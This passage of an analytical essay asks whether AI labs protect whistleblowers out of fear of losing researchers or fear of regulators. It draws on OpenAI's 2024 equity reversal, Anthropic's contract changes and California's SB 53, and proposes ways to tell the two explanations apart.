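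OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 fits this explanation well. The threat to vested equity affected everyone who might leave, including people with no interest in safety. The company had also just lost Jan Leike, a leader of its superalignment team, who publicly accused it of neglecting safety and joined Anthropic later that month. A manager worried about more resignations would have wanted to remove the equity threat quickly, whatever the SEC might do.

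This fear can influence managers even if nothing is disclosed outside the lab, because employees may resign over something they learn at work. But it can also encourage secrecy. If researchers would leave on hearing that managers had ignored a dangerous test result, managers could correct their decision or make sure that fewer researchers heard about it. A lab can hide a test result for much longer than OpenAI could hide its exit terms, which each departing employee had to read.

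The two fears predict different behaviour:

| What to compare | Fear of losing staff | Fear of disclosure to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains protection | Researchers whom rivals want to hire, in any country | Employees whom the law protects |
| When a lab changes its rules | After resignations or rival offers | After a subpoena or a new law |
| Which terms it changes | Equity and the right to criticise the company | Terms that restrict reports to officials |
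| What happens if researchers become easier to replace | Protection weakens | Protection stays much the same |

On the existing evidence, OpenAI's decision not to cancel vested equity fits the middle column. Its October policy could fit either column. Fear of American regulators does not easily explain why Anthropic removed gagging terms from contracts outside the United States, but the change could reflect concern for the company's reputation as well as for its staff. OpenAI's dismissal of three well-known safety researchers suggests that fear of losing such people does not always determine what a lab does.

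A lab's treatment of contractors would be a useful test of why it protects whistleblowers, because SB 53 does not protect contractors and they are often easier to replace than senior researchers. If a lab gave them the same protection as employees, neither fear of regulators nor fear of resignations would fully explain it. The lab's policies at its offices abroad would better distinguish the two fears. Where local law is weak but rivals are recruiting, a lab that fears regulators would offer less protection than in California, while a lab that fears resignations would offer about the same.

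Internal documents could settle some of this more directly. Exit interviews would show how many people left over safety or secrecy, and messages from the weeks before a policy change might show whether managers were discussing resignations, journalists or regulators. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's documents public, but messages that included the company's lawyers may be legally privileged and so withheld.
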